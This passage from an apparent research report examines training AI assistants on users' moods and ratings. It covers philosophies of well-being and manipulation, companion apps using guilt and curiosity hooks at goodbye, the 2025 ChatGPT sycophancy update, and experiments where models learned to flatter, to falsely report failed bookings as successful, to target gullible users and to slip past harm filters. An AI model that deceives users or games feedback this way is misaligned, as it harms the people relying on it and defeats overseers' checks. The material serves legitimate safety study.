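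Adaptation gives a system that maximises total mood two bad incentives. The system gets little reward for lasting improvements, because the person soon stops noticing them, and may get more from a steady supply of small new pleasures. It also gets little penalty for damage that people get used to. If Maya would stop missing her sister after a few weeks, losing that relationship would lower the system's score only for those weeks.

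*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (2024) tries to build this kind of change into the reward. It adds a model of allostasis, in which the body's normal level shifts under repeated stimulation, so that a system can compare the short-term and long-term effects of a behaviour on people's pleasure. This could help identify pleasures that wear off, but it would give no reason to object to a pleasure that lasts.

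### What she thinks of her life, and what she wants

If the goal is life satisfaction, Maya decides what counts as a good outcome by judging how well her life as a whole is going. Hibbard chose this measure in 2005 partly because it lets people define their own well-being. Plant (2020), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, notes that the idea is popular among social scientists but that philosophers rarely discuss it. Maya might feel wretched for an evening after the candid reply without rating her life any lower, and she might later be glad she heard it.

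But Maya's judgment of her life depends on her standards as well as on the life itself. Amartya Sen has long argued that people who live with lasting deprivation may lower their hopes to what seems possible and then report that they are content. An assistant could produce the same effect on purpose. If it persuaded Maya that sisters always drift apart, she would be more satisfied with her life even though it hadn't improved.

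According to desire theories, how well a person is doing depends on whether the world is as they want it to be. A desire can be satisfied without the person feeling anything or even knowing. If Maya wants her sister's forgiveness and her sister quietly forgives her, that desire is satisfied before Maya hears of it, and a camera pointed at Maya's face could not detect the change.

The theory also explains what is wrong with the experience machine, which would give someone who wants to write a novel only the experience of writing one. The endorsing reply has the same defect, because Maya wants to have done nothing wrong, and telling her so doesn't make it true.

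But Maya also wants to hear comforting words tonight and to be on good terms with her sister. An objective that adds up satisfied desires has to weigh these against each other, and if it weighs them by how strongly she feels them tonight, the desire for comfort may count for more. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires she would have if she were well informed, or the desires she wishes she had. The designer must then predict desires that Maya may not have yet.

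Derek Parfit described a worse problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone injects you with an addictive drug that gives you no pleasure. Every morning you wake with a very strong desire for another dose, and you get one. Adding up satisfied desires implies that your life keeps improving, which seems absurd. An assistant that made Maya crave its reassurance and then supplied it would raise its score in the same way.

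Parfit answered by counting only preferences about one's life as a whole, since most people would prefer a life without the craving. Plant argues that this version of the desire theory is the same as the life satisfaction theory. If so, it has the same problem of lowered standards.

The Happier Lives Institute also objects to every theory of this kind, arguing that people want friendship because it is valuable, not the other way around.

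### Flourishing

According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, can make a life better even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them. In a related tradition going back to Aristotle, a good life consists of exercising human capacities well, through virtues such as courage and practical wisdom. Researchers who want to measure how well a life goes in this broad sense often call it flourishing.

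Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, use a standard list of six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, social relationships, and financial security. They reject a simple average because a gain in one domain can hide a loss in another. If the isolating assistant raised Maya's happiness score by 30 points and cut her relationships score by 20, with nothing else changed, her average would rise by nearly two points. Under the safeguards they propose, the damage to her relationships would be unacceptable however happy she became.

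This target handles both the drug and the steady 80 better than the others so far, since neither restores Maya's relationship with her sister. Its drawback is that someone has to write the list. If her sister had been violent towards her for years, breaking off contact might be very good for Maya, yet a crude score for family relationships would count it as a loss. The weights also need a justification that does not depend on what Maya enjoys or wants, and she may reasonably ask why an assistant should hold her to them. Ruan and colleagues say that their framework is not a ready-made reward function and that nobody has yet tested it in a field trial.

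### When feeling bad is right

All the targets so far treat a bad feeling as a harm, or as a means to something better. Philosophers in another tradition ask whether an emotion fits its object. Fear fits danger, guilt fits wrongdoing, grief fits loss and anger fits injustice. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish fit from whether the emotion is useful or morally good to have. For example, it may be wrong to laugh at a joke during a funeral, but amusement still fits the joke if it is funny.

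Maya was partly at fault, so some guilt is appropriate. If a mood of 50 suits an evening on which she has hurt her sister, the candid reply leaves her at exactly that level, while the isolating reply leaves her 30 points away from it and the endorsing reply 35. On this view, the endorsing reply is flawed even if it never harms her later, because it leaves her feeling innocent when she isn't.

Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that victims' anger at injustice can be apt even when it is counterproductive. Critics often tell victims to calm down because anger will hurt their cause, but Srinivasan considers having to choose between apt anger and one's own interests a kind of injustice in itself. A system that soothed every angry user would make that choice for them, and would always choose against anger.

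Adapting quickly to a loss may have a downside. Dan Moller's *Love and Death* (2007) discusses research finding that many widows and widowers recover sooner than they had expected. Moller finds this partly regrettable, because people who recover so quickly may lose sight of how much the person they loved mattered. An assistant rewarded for lifting mood would try to speed up the recovery further.

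How well emotions fit a person's circumstances is a poor objective on its own. A death is still a loss ten years later, so a reward for matching grief to loss could favour mourning that never eases. The system would also earn full reward when people in terrible circumstances feel terrible, so it would have no reason to help them. It could even earn more by making a cheerful person in those circumstances feel worse.

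The assistant also hears only Maya's account, so it may judge her too kindly or, if she tends to blame herself, too harshly. Fit works better as a limit on how a system improves someone's mood. The system can try to relieve Maya's guilt by helping her apologise, but it must not convince her that there was nothing to apologise for.

### Training on expression

Hume AI, a company that builds models of vocal and facial expression, argues that people's reactions should remain central. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, Alan Cowen notes that recommendation systems often learn to keep people on an app for longer, whether or not this is good for them. He argues that if these systems learned instead from signs that something had gone right or wrong, they could become better at making people happy over time. A digital assistant, for example, could learn from the exasperation in a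 user's voice.

Cowen accepts that earlier attempts to measure expression were poor. Many assumed six basic emotions and were trained on posed photographs, mostly of white American students. Vocal expressions alone, such as laughs and sighs, can convey at least 28 meanings. Cowen also argues that neural networks with enough data already pick up emotional cues on their own, which gives people little control over how the networks respond. Measuring expression openly would at least make those cues visible.

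For Maya, this could be better than counting hearts or hours, because a system that detected the growing sadness in her voice might stop favouring the isolating reply. But happiness over time is still the hedonist's target, and the system would still earn a high reward if Maya sounded content with only the assistant for company.

In Cowen's example, a social media feed should treat a user's anger as a sign that something is wrong, not as welcome engagement. That is right when the feed has been provoking people to hold their attention. But if the user is angry about a real injustice, the problem is outside the feed, and the feed can make the anger disappear by hiding the news.

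### Positive alignment

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose aiming for flourishing instead. They argue that most safety research specifies what a system should avoid but not what it should try to achieve. Training on preferences does not solve this problem, because people may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to real understanding.

Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose between pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and virtue, and expect the four to support one another. Practising a virtue helps someone reach worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and then happiness. Maya, for example, might find the courage to apologise, reconcile with her sister and feel better, but her sister might also refuse to speak to her. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of a good life can conflict and that people in different cultures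 and stages of life trade them off differently. Training an AI with a reward requires settling those conflicts somehow, and the paper, which is a research agenda, does not offer a formula for doing so.

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that assessment should look past passing emotions to changes in a person's autonomy, skills and resilience, and ask whether the system has helped the person grow or made them dependent. Because such changes take a long time to appear, they suggest early indicators. One is whether people feel more capable, more connected to others and more in charge of their own choices. Another is whether an assistant helps someone finish a task while teaching them to manage it alone next time. By that standard, a good conversation might leave Maya better able to handle the next quarrel without asking the assistant. These indicators are also proxies, since a system could make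 her feel more capable without improving her ability to handle quarrels.

The paper's safeguard against paternalism is to let users and communities choose what the system should pursue. If a user asks for help living up to long-term goals, the assistant may hold them to those goals against a passing wish. Another user may want a system that simply follows instructions. This safeguard protects Maya if she has asked for candour and regrets it on the evening of the quarrel. It helps her less if she has deliberately chosen a companion that always takes her side. The assistant could then go on endorsing her while the quarrel with her sister hardened, but overriding her choice would impose someone else's idea of a good life on her.

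## When does influencing someone's feelings become manipulation?

Even if everyone agreed that phoning her sister would be good for Maya, an assistant could get her to do it in ways she would resent. It might frighten her, or invent a story about a woman who never made up with her own sister. Whether such influence is manipulative depends on how it works as well as on its outcome.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers people reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative when it is neither.

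### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or partners. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these chatbots do when a user says goodbye.

Researchers audited six popular chatbot apps, with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, playing the user. After GPT-4o and a chatbot had exchanged four pairs of messages, the researchers sent a farewell picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now." They classified 200 replies from each app. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness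 app called Flourish, used such a tactic. Because the chats were very short and a model played the user, the audit is better evidence of the apps' default behaviour than of what long-standing users experience.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot named Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

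| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell (wording differed between experiments) | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: the chatbot pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
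| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no role for enjoyment or guilt, although some of the lines seem designed to make people feel guilty. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after one of the five tactics. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person answered politely, sometimes reassuring Jessie.

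The curiosity hook was the most effective line, probably in part because it is polite to answer an unfinished thought with "Sure, what is it?" Still, it kept people chatting after they had just said they were leaving, and it worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen. Readers rated it more manipulative than a neutral farewell but were no more inclined to quit the app, so a company that tracked only cancellations would see no reason to drop it.

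### Rival accounts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes a family of accounts in which manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest examples are imaginary, such as a voice assistant that plays a tone too faint to notice, making listeners uneasy whenever they are about to hang up. The listeners can't weigh an influence they don't notice. Taken literally, this account leaves out guilt trips, because someone who hears "I need you!" can still think about it. If any non-rational influence counts as bypassing reason, the account covers too much, including graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body.

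Another group of theories treats manipulation as trickery. In a 1996 paper that the entry quotes, Robert Noggle argued that norms govern beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of those norms. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. This explains why "Please don't leave, I need you!" is manipulative when an app says it, since the plea invites more guilt than closing an app deserves. The account explains emotional blackmail less well. If a man threatens to sulk unless his friend gives in, her fear that he will sulk is accurate, yet most people would call the threat manipulative. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover mistakes of every kind, including giving in to pressure against one's better judgement.

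Others explain manipulation as a kind of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that a refusal to take a drug would be upsetting. The patient, unconvinced but intimidated, agrees. They classify such cases, which fall between persuasion and force, as manipulation. "You're just going to leave?" works similarly by making it awkward to go. But the curiosity hook applies hardly any pressure, so a rule that prohibited only pressure would permit it. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure accept that manipulation also takes other forms.

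Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is hidden influence, in which the manipulator exploits a person's cognitive or emotional weaknesses to steer their decisions without their noticing. One of their cases is a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which reportedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt worthless. Facebook called the report misleading. In another case, similar to the goodbyes, the Uber app might tell drivers who tried to log off that they were ten dollars short of an arbitrary total.

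Susser and colleagues defend secrecy as the test of manipulation with two examples about someone who loves martinis but should not drink. In one, friends openly parade martinis in front of the person, who gives in. In the other, friends who know that the person worries about gaining weight secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person stays sober. They judge only the secret campaign manipulative, even though it led to the better decision.

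Klenk (2021) replies in *(Online) manipulation* with cases of open manipulation. Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father, Mike, tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. In another case, a man openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, so that the colleague will relapse and lose a promotion. This is much like parading the martinis, but here it is hard to deny that the man is being manipulative.

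Klenk adds the more general objection that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. Whether a salesman manipulates a customer would then depend on how alert the customer is, and it would be tempting to educate the public instead of restraining the salesman.

On Klenk's own account, someone acts manipulatively if two things are true:

1. They use some method to get a person to do, think or feel something.
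2. They disregard whether the method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* now prefers "indifference", because a manipulator may plan with great care. Mike's guilt trip counts, and so does a notification that an app sends only because it brings people back. The difficulty is that much else counts too. Someone who hugs a crying friend wants the friend to feel calmer, and may not care whether the hug reveals any reason to be calm. Klenk accepts such results by treating manipulation as a neutral term, so a developer still needs another way to tell harmful indifference from harmless indifference.

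### From definitions to constraints

Each account would lead to a different constraint on training, and none of the constraints could rely on a mood score alone.

| Account | Possible constraint | What developers would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed reason | Give no reward for effects that disappear on reflection | Feelings and choices with and without time to think |
| Faulty mental state | Penalise the gap between the feeling a reply produces and the feeling the facts warrant | The facts, including those the user leaves out |
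| Pressure | Penalise replies that make it harder to refuse or leave | How often people have to repeat a refusal or a goodbye |
| Hidden influence | Require the assistant to disclose what it is trying to bring about | Whether users can say what a reply was meant to achieve |
| Indifference | Reward a reply only if good reasons explain why the system chose it | Whether the reply changes when the reasons do |

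Klenk's account applies most directly to training on people's reactions. If the reward is a smile or a mood score, training favours whatever produces it, whether or not the reply gives the person a reason to feel better. Klenk also doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most of them could not grasp causes. That doubt is weaker now that language models can discuss reasons at length. But an assistant that explains its reply well may still have chosen it because similar replies scored well in training. Developers could test for this by giving the assistant two versions of Maya's story, one in which she was at fault and one in which she was not. If it told her in both cases that she did nothing wrong, her conduct would not explain the reply.

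Disclosure is easier to put into practice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective, examines an interface that exposes manipulative tactics during a conversation. It judges whether the interface helps by the shift in users' beliefs. But knowing about a risk may not be enough. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 people who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Some worried about dependency and one-sided validation but carried on because other help was too expensive, unavailable or embarrassing to ask for. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited only people who already used chatbots this way, but it shows that people can be aware of the risks and still rely on chatbots.

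### Fear of a real danger

None of this requires an assistant to avoid emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two examples of non-rational influence that does not seem manipulative: a warning about texting while driving that works by frightening people, and a moral argument that works by asking them to imagine being on the receiving end.

Such fear is legitimate when it fits the danger and draws attention to a reason for acting that the person already has. The influence is also open, so the person can question it. If an assistant warned Maya that her sister might stop calling, and the messages Maya had shared supported this, her fear would reflect her actual situation. But the danger, though real, would not excuse using the same warning to keep her talking past midnight.

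An appeal to someone's feelings can be accurate and still be illegitimate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes. Everything they say may be true, but it will make you more afraid than the risk warrants. A filter that checked replies for false statements would not catch this.

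Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation is always wrong. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her to help her keep to her decision. Many people would excuse the friend but still prefer an honest method. In training, this view would correspond to a penalty for manipulation that other benefits can outweigh, so the size of the penalty matters. A 20-point penalty would cut the endorsing reply's score for Maya's evening from 85 to 65, which is still higher than the candid reply's 50.

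### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Most philosophers who write about manipulation have a human manipulator in mind. Carroll and colleagues instead ask how an AI system might manipulate people without its designers intending it. They set out four possible conditions for defining manipulation and explain the difficulties with each.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward during training. Researchers use causal diagrams to make this idea precise. A chatbot rewarded for every message after a goodbye would have an incentive to delay people's departure. It might never act on that incentive, for instance because it had too little training to discover a tactic that worked. Even without such an incentive, an untrained system that outputs random words could very occasionally produce a guilt trip.

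Intent separates such accidents from a pattern. Under the definition Carroll and colleagues use, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense does not imply that the system is conscious or relieve its designers of responsibility. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a similar notion of intent to interpret the EU's ban on purposefully manipulative techniques.

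Carroll and colleagues describe several ways to test for intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended if the system performed it, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. For a result to be intended, Ashton requires that the system can observe it, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Both tests depend on knowing what the system expects and values, which researchers cannot directly observe in a language model.

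Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Developers could test a companion chatbot against this definition by retraining it with simulated users who leave immediately if it tries to make them feel guilty but stay if it makes them curious. If the chatbot switched from guilt to curiosity, its behaviour would depend on what keeps people talking and would not be just a habit copied from novels. However, retraining could produce that switch without the chatbot doing any planning during a conversation. In a stricter test, developers would change the simulated user's responses halfway through a chat and check whether the chatbot changed tactics without further training.

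Nobody has published such a test for the companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the lines came from optimisation, developers' instructions or some other part of training. Some philosophers would say an algorithm without intentions cannot manipulate, while others would say it can in a looser sense. One could also call it manipulative because its designers took too little care over how it influences people. This reasoning fits training on people's reactions, because the developers choose the reward even if they foresee none of the tactics it will produce.

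Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it but do not agree. Mike's guilt trip would then be coercion, which seems wrong because Janice was still free to go to New York. Covertness is also hard to measure, because users may misunderstand what a system does, and asking them whether it tried to change them may prompt them to say yes.

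Judging whether a conversation harmed someone requires comparing how they are afterwards with how they would have been otherwise. How they were before the conversation is a poor baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better. The experiment with Jessie had a better baseline, a randomly assigned group that received a neutral farewell. People who got the curiosity hook stayed about 82 seconds longer than that group. It is less clear whether this harmed them, because nobody measured how they felt the next day or how repeated delays would affect a regular user.

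Carroll and colleagues reject the stricter view that all intentional influence is manipulative. A program that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and students can reasonably ask for that. The researchers expect training incentives to cause much of the manipulation that AI systems learn, so changing those incentives could reduce it even if people still disagree about the definition.

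### Maya's three replies

Suppose an assistant's training rewarded Maya's mood that evening, and she really was partly at fault. The accounts then differ on whether each reply manipulates her.

| Account | Candid | Endorsing | Isolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Faulty mental state | No | Yes: relief she has no grounds for | Yes: distrust she has no grounds for |
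| Pressure | No | No | Only if it makes leaving feel like a betrayal |
| Hidden influence | No, if its aim is plain | Yes, if she takes it for an honest verdict | Yes, if she cannot see how it makes her more reliant |
| Indifference | No, if the facts explain the reply | Yes | Yes |
| Carroll's four conditions | No: it earns less and does no harm | Probably, if tests show intent | Probably, if tests show intent |

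If Maya's sister had been wholly to blame, Maya's relief would be justified, and the endorsing reply would not be manipulative on Noggle's account. It could still be manipulative on Klenk's account, because the assistant would have told Maya the same thing whatever she had done.

Maya might also ask openly for comfort, saying she knows she was partly at fault but wants someone on her side tonight. A comforting reply would hide nothing from her, so it would pass the test of hidden influence. It would pass Noggle's test only if it didn't persuade her that she was blameless.

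Even the candid reply can be manipulative on Klenk's account, although Maya would hear the truth and benefit from it. If training rewarded her mood a month later, the system might choose candour only because it predicted a mood score of 75, and it would switch to flattery for any user if that would raise their later mood.

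## What do models learn when users' reactions are the reward?

A reward that favours flattery does not necessarily produce a flattering model. The evidence on what happens in practice comes from one commercial product with hundreds of millions of users and from experiments with simulated users.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users complained that it praised everything. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists more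 serious effects: the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and to the user's liking. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

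As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives the candid reply to Maya 0.8 and the endorsing reply 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share *w* of the reward, the candid reply gets a reward of 0.8 − 0.5*w* and the endorsing reply gets 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The candid reply scores higher as long as *w* is below a third. If *w* starts at zero, two changes that each raise it by 0.2 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would give the endorsing reply the higher reward.

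OpenAI's new model did well on prepared sets of test questions, but none of the sets used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the model and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

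The trial could hardly have revealed a problem because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the replies. Similarly, at Meta, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 across ten past updates between the hearts their reward model predicted and the hearts users gave. They still warned that this reward model, used alone, would mainly favour a positive tone.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, from March, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described that version as too sycophantic as well, but OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it.

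The OpenAI case is the best evidence that the problem can arise outside a laboratory, but it does not isolate the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures for sycophancy before and after. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, but nobody has compared those people with similar users of a less flattering model.

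In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Return visits would be a poor measure of long-term satisfaction, since they had counted in favour of the flattering version.

### How training magnifies a preference for agreement

Raters need only a mild preference for agreement to produce a strongly agreeable model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why, using the standard form of training, which raises the reward while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. In theory, the best policy under those terms changes the probability of each reply as follows:

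new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(*β* × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and *β* measures how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose an assistant endorses Maya 30% of the time before training and is otherwise candid. The reward is her mood that evening divided by 100, which is 0.85 if the assistant endorses her and 0.50 if it is candid. With these same rewards, training would make it endorse her 46% of the time at *β* = 2, 71% at *β* = 5 and 93% at *β* = 10.

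The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with users before training. If the assistant had endorsed her only 1% of the time, *β* = 2 would raise that to 2%. Training has little agreement to amplify in a model that answers the same way whatever the user believes.

Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with false beliefs increases exactly when agreeing replies tend to receive high rewards. Under weak optimization pressure, this depends on whether agreeing replies receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones. To measure how often they do, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

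They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. So optimisation can also make a model more truthful if the reward favours truthful replies. However, these questions had known answers, and a rater who can look up a fact may be unable to check Maya's account of her sister.

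Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, because that person shares any mistake in the message. Thumbs-up ratings are collected this way.

### Learning which users to mislead

Flattery is a mild result compared with what Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced on purpose. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

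1. The model replied to simulated users.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

They stopped when the ratings no longer rose. The four settings differed in why a user might reward a bad reply.

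| Setting | Why the ratings mislead | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Help with a booking | The user cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Report success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who takes the risk enjoys it at first and rates later replies higher | Leave out the dangers |
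| Political questions | The user likes agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved almost perfectly in most settings. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. Gemma 2 models showed the same pattern at sizes up to 27 billion parameters, about three times the size of the Llama model.

Williams and colleagues designed these users to be exploitable, and they acknowledge that parts of the design are unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always failed, and risky choices always turned out pleasantly in the short run. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often such behaviour arises in real products, but it shows that ordinary training on ratings can overcome a model's safety training without anyone asking for harmful behaviour.

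In a variant of the therapy setting, only some users were susceptible. These users gave high ratings when the model approved of their habits, while the others preferred replies that were kind but set limits. Before each conversation, the model received notes about the user's life and character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

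The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which might have made them too easy for the model to identify. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both types, the researchers removed that clue in several ways. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for the susceptible and blue for the rest, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another, both types of user opened with the same message, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with the others, who had never rewarded such replies.

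The rewards covered only one or two exchanges. Trials with up to ten exchanges did not make the model notably more harmful, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective.

### Safeguards that changed the behaviour

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training, did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

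The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the highly rated conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often helped, but none worked best in every case.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by suggesting that a festival of subtitled films might be tiring. Ratings stayed high because users who no longer wanted a ticket did not mind not getting one. This happened even though the researchers had told the filter that users could not see the tool fail and that hiding the failure was deceptive.

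Even when the filter caught the obvious cases, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll (2024) compared the process to whack-a-mole, because as long as the ratings still reward manipulation, removing one form leaves room for another that is harder to see.

Williams and colleagues also had one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading what the user had said, even though it had not been trained on such reasoning. The written reasoning may not match the process that produced the reply. Either way, it is a poor safeguard if training on ratings can leave a model with sincere-sounding explanations for bad advice.

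### A lower bar for everyone

Many people who want validation give no sign of it. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns from such users when it cannot tell which ones they are. They used the simulated users from RLVER, Wang and colleagues' method of rewarding a model with a simulated user's final mood score. Of these simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

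The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same small model used in RLVER. They set the share of validation-seeking users to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% and kept the training method the same. They did three training runs at each share except 12%, which had one.

They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged half the writers to be at fault and half not. Two language models from different families read every reply and marked it as endorsing the writer if it said the writer was not in the wrong and named nothing the writer had done wrong. A warm reply that also told Maya what she had done wrong would not normally count as an endorsement. Two people who had not been told the hypothesis labelled 150 replies. Where they agreed, each judge model matched them at least 96% of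 the time.

Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the writers who were at fault. After training without validation-seeking users, it endorsed 34% to 36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users raised the rate by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other, which amounts to roughly 15 to 22 points at a share of 50%.

Individual runs varied widely. When writers asked for honesty, one run where a quarter of users sought validation produced a larger rise than one of the runs where half did, so the trend depends on all ten runs together. A third, more lenient judge also found a rise, but only about one point for every ten.

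Asking for honesty made almost no difference. Some posts included a line asking the model to say directly if the writer was in the wrong. In the runs where a quarter or half of users sought validation, endorsement of at-fault writers rose by 11.1 points with this request and 12.7 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Even before training, the request reduced endorsement of these writers by only a little under four points.

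### Discrimination and criterion

A model might endorse more people who are at fault because it can no longer identify them, or because it still can but endorses people more readily. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, distinguishes between these two explanations.

The model can be described as if it scored each post for how blameless the writer seems and endorsed every writer who scored above a threshold. Blameless writers tend to score higher than writers at fault, but the two groups' scores overlap. *Discrimination* is how far apart the groups' scores are, and the *criterion* is the threshold. With no discrimination, the model would endorse the same share of both groups. If only the criterion dropped, it would endorse more writers in each group, but still endorse a larger share of the blameless ones.

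Both quantities come from two percentages. Let *H* be the share of blameless writers whom the model endorses and *F* the share of at-fault writers whom it endorses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Then

discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

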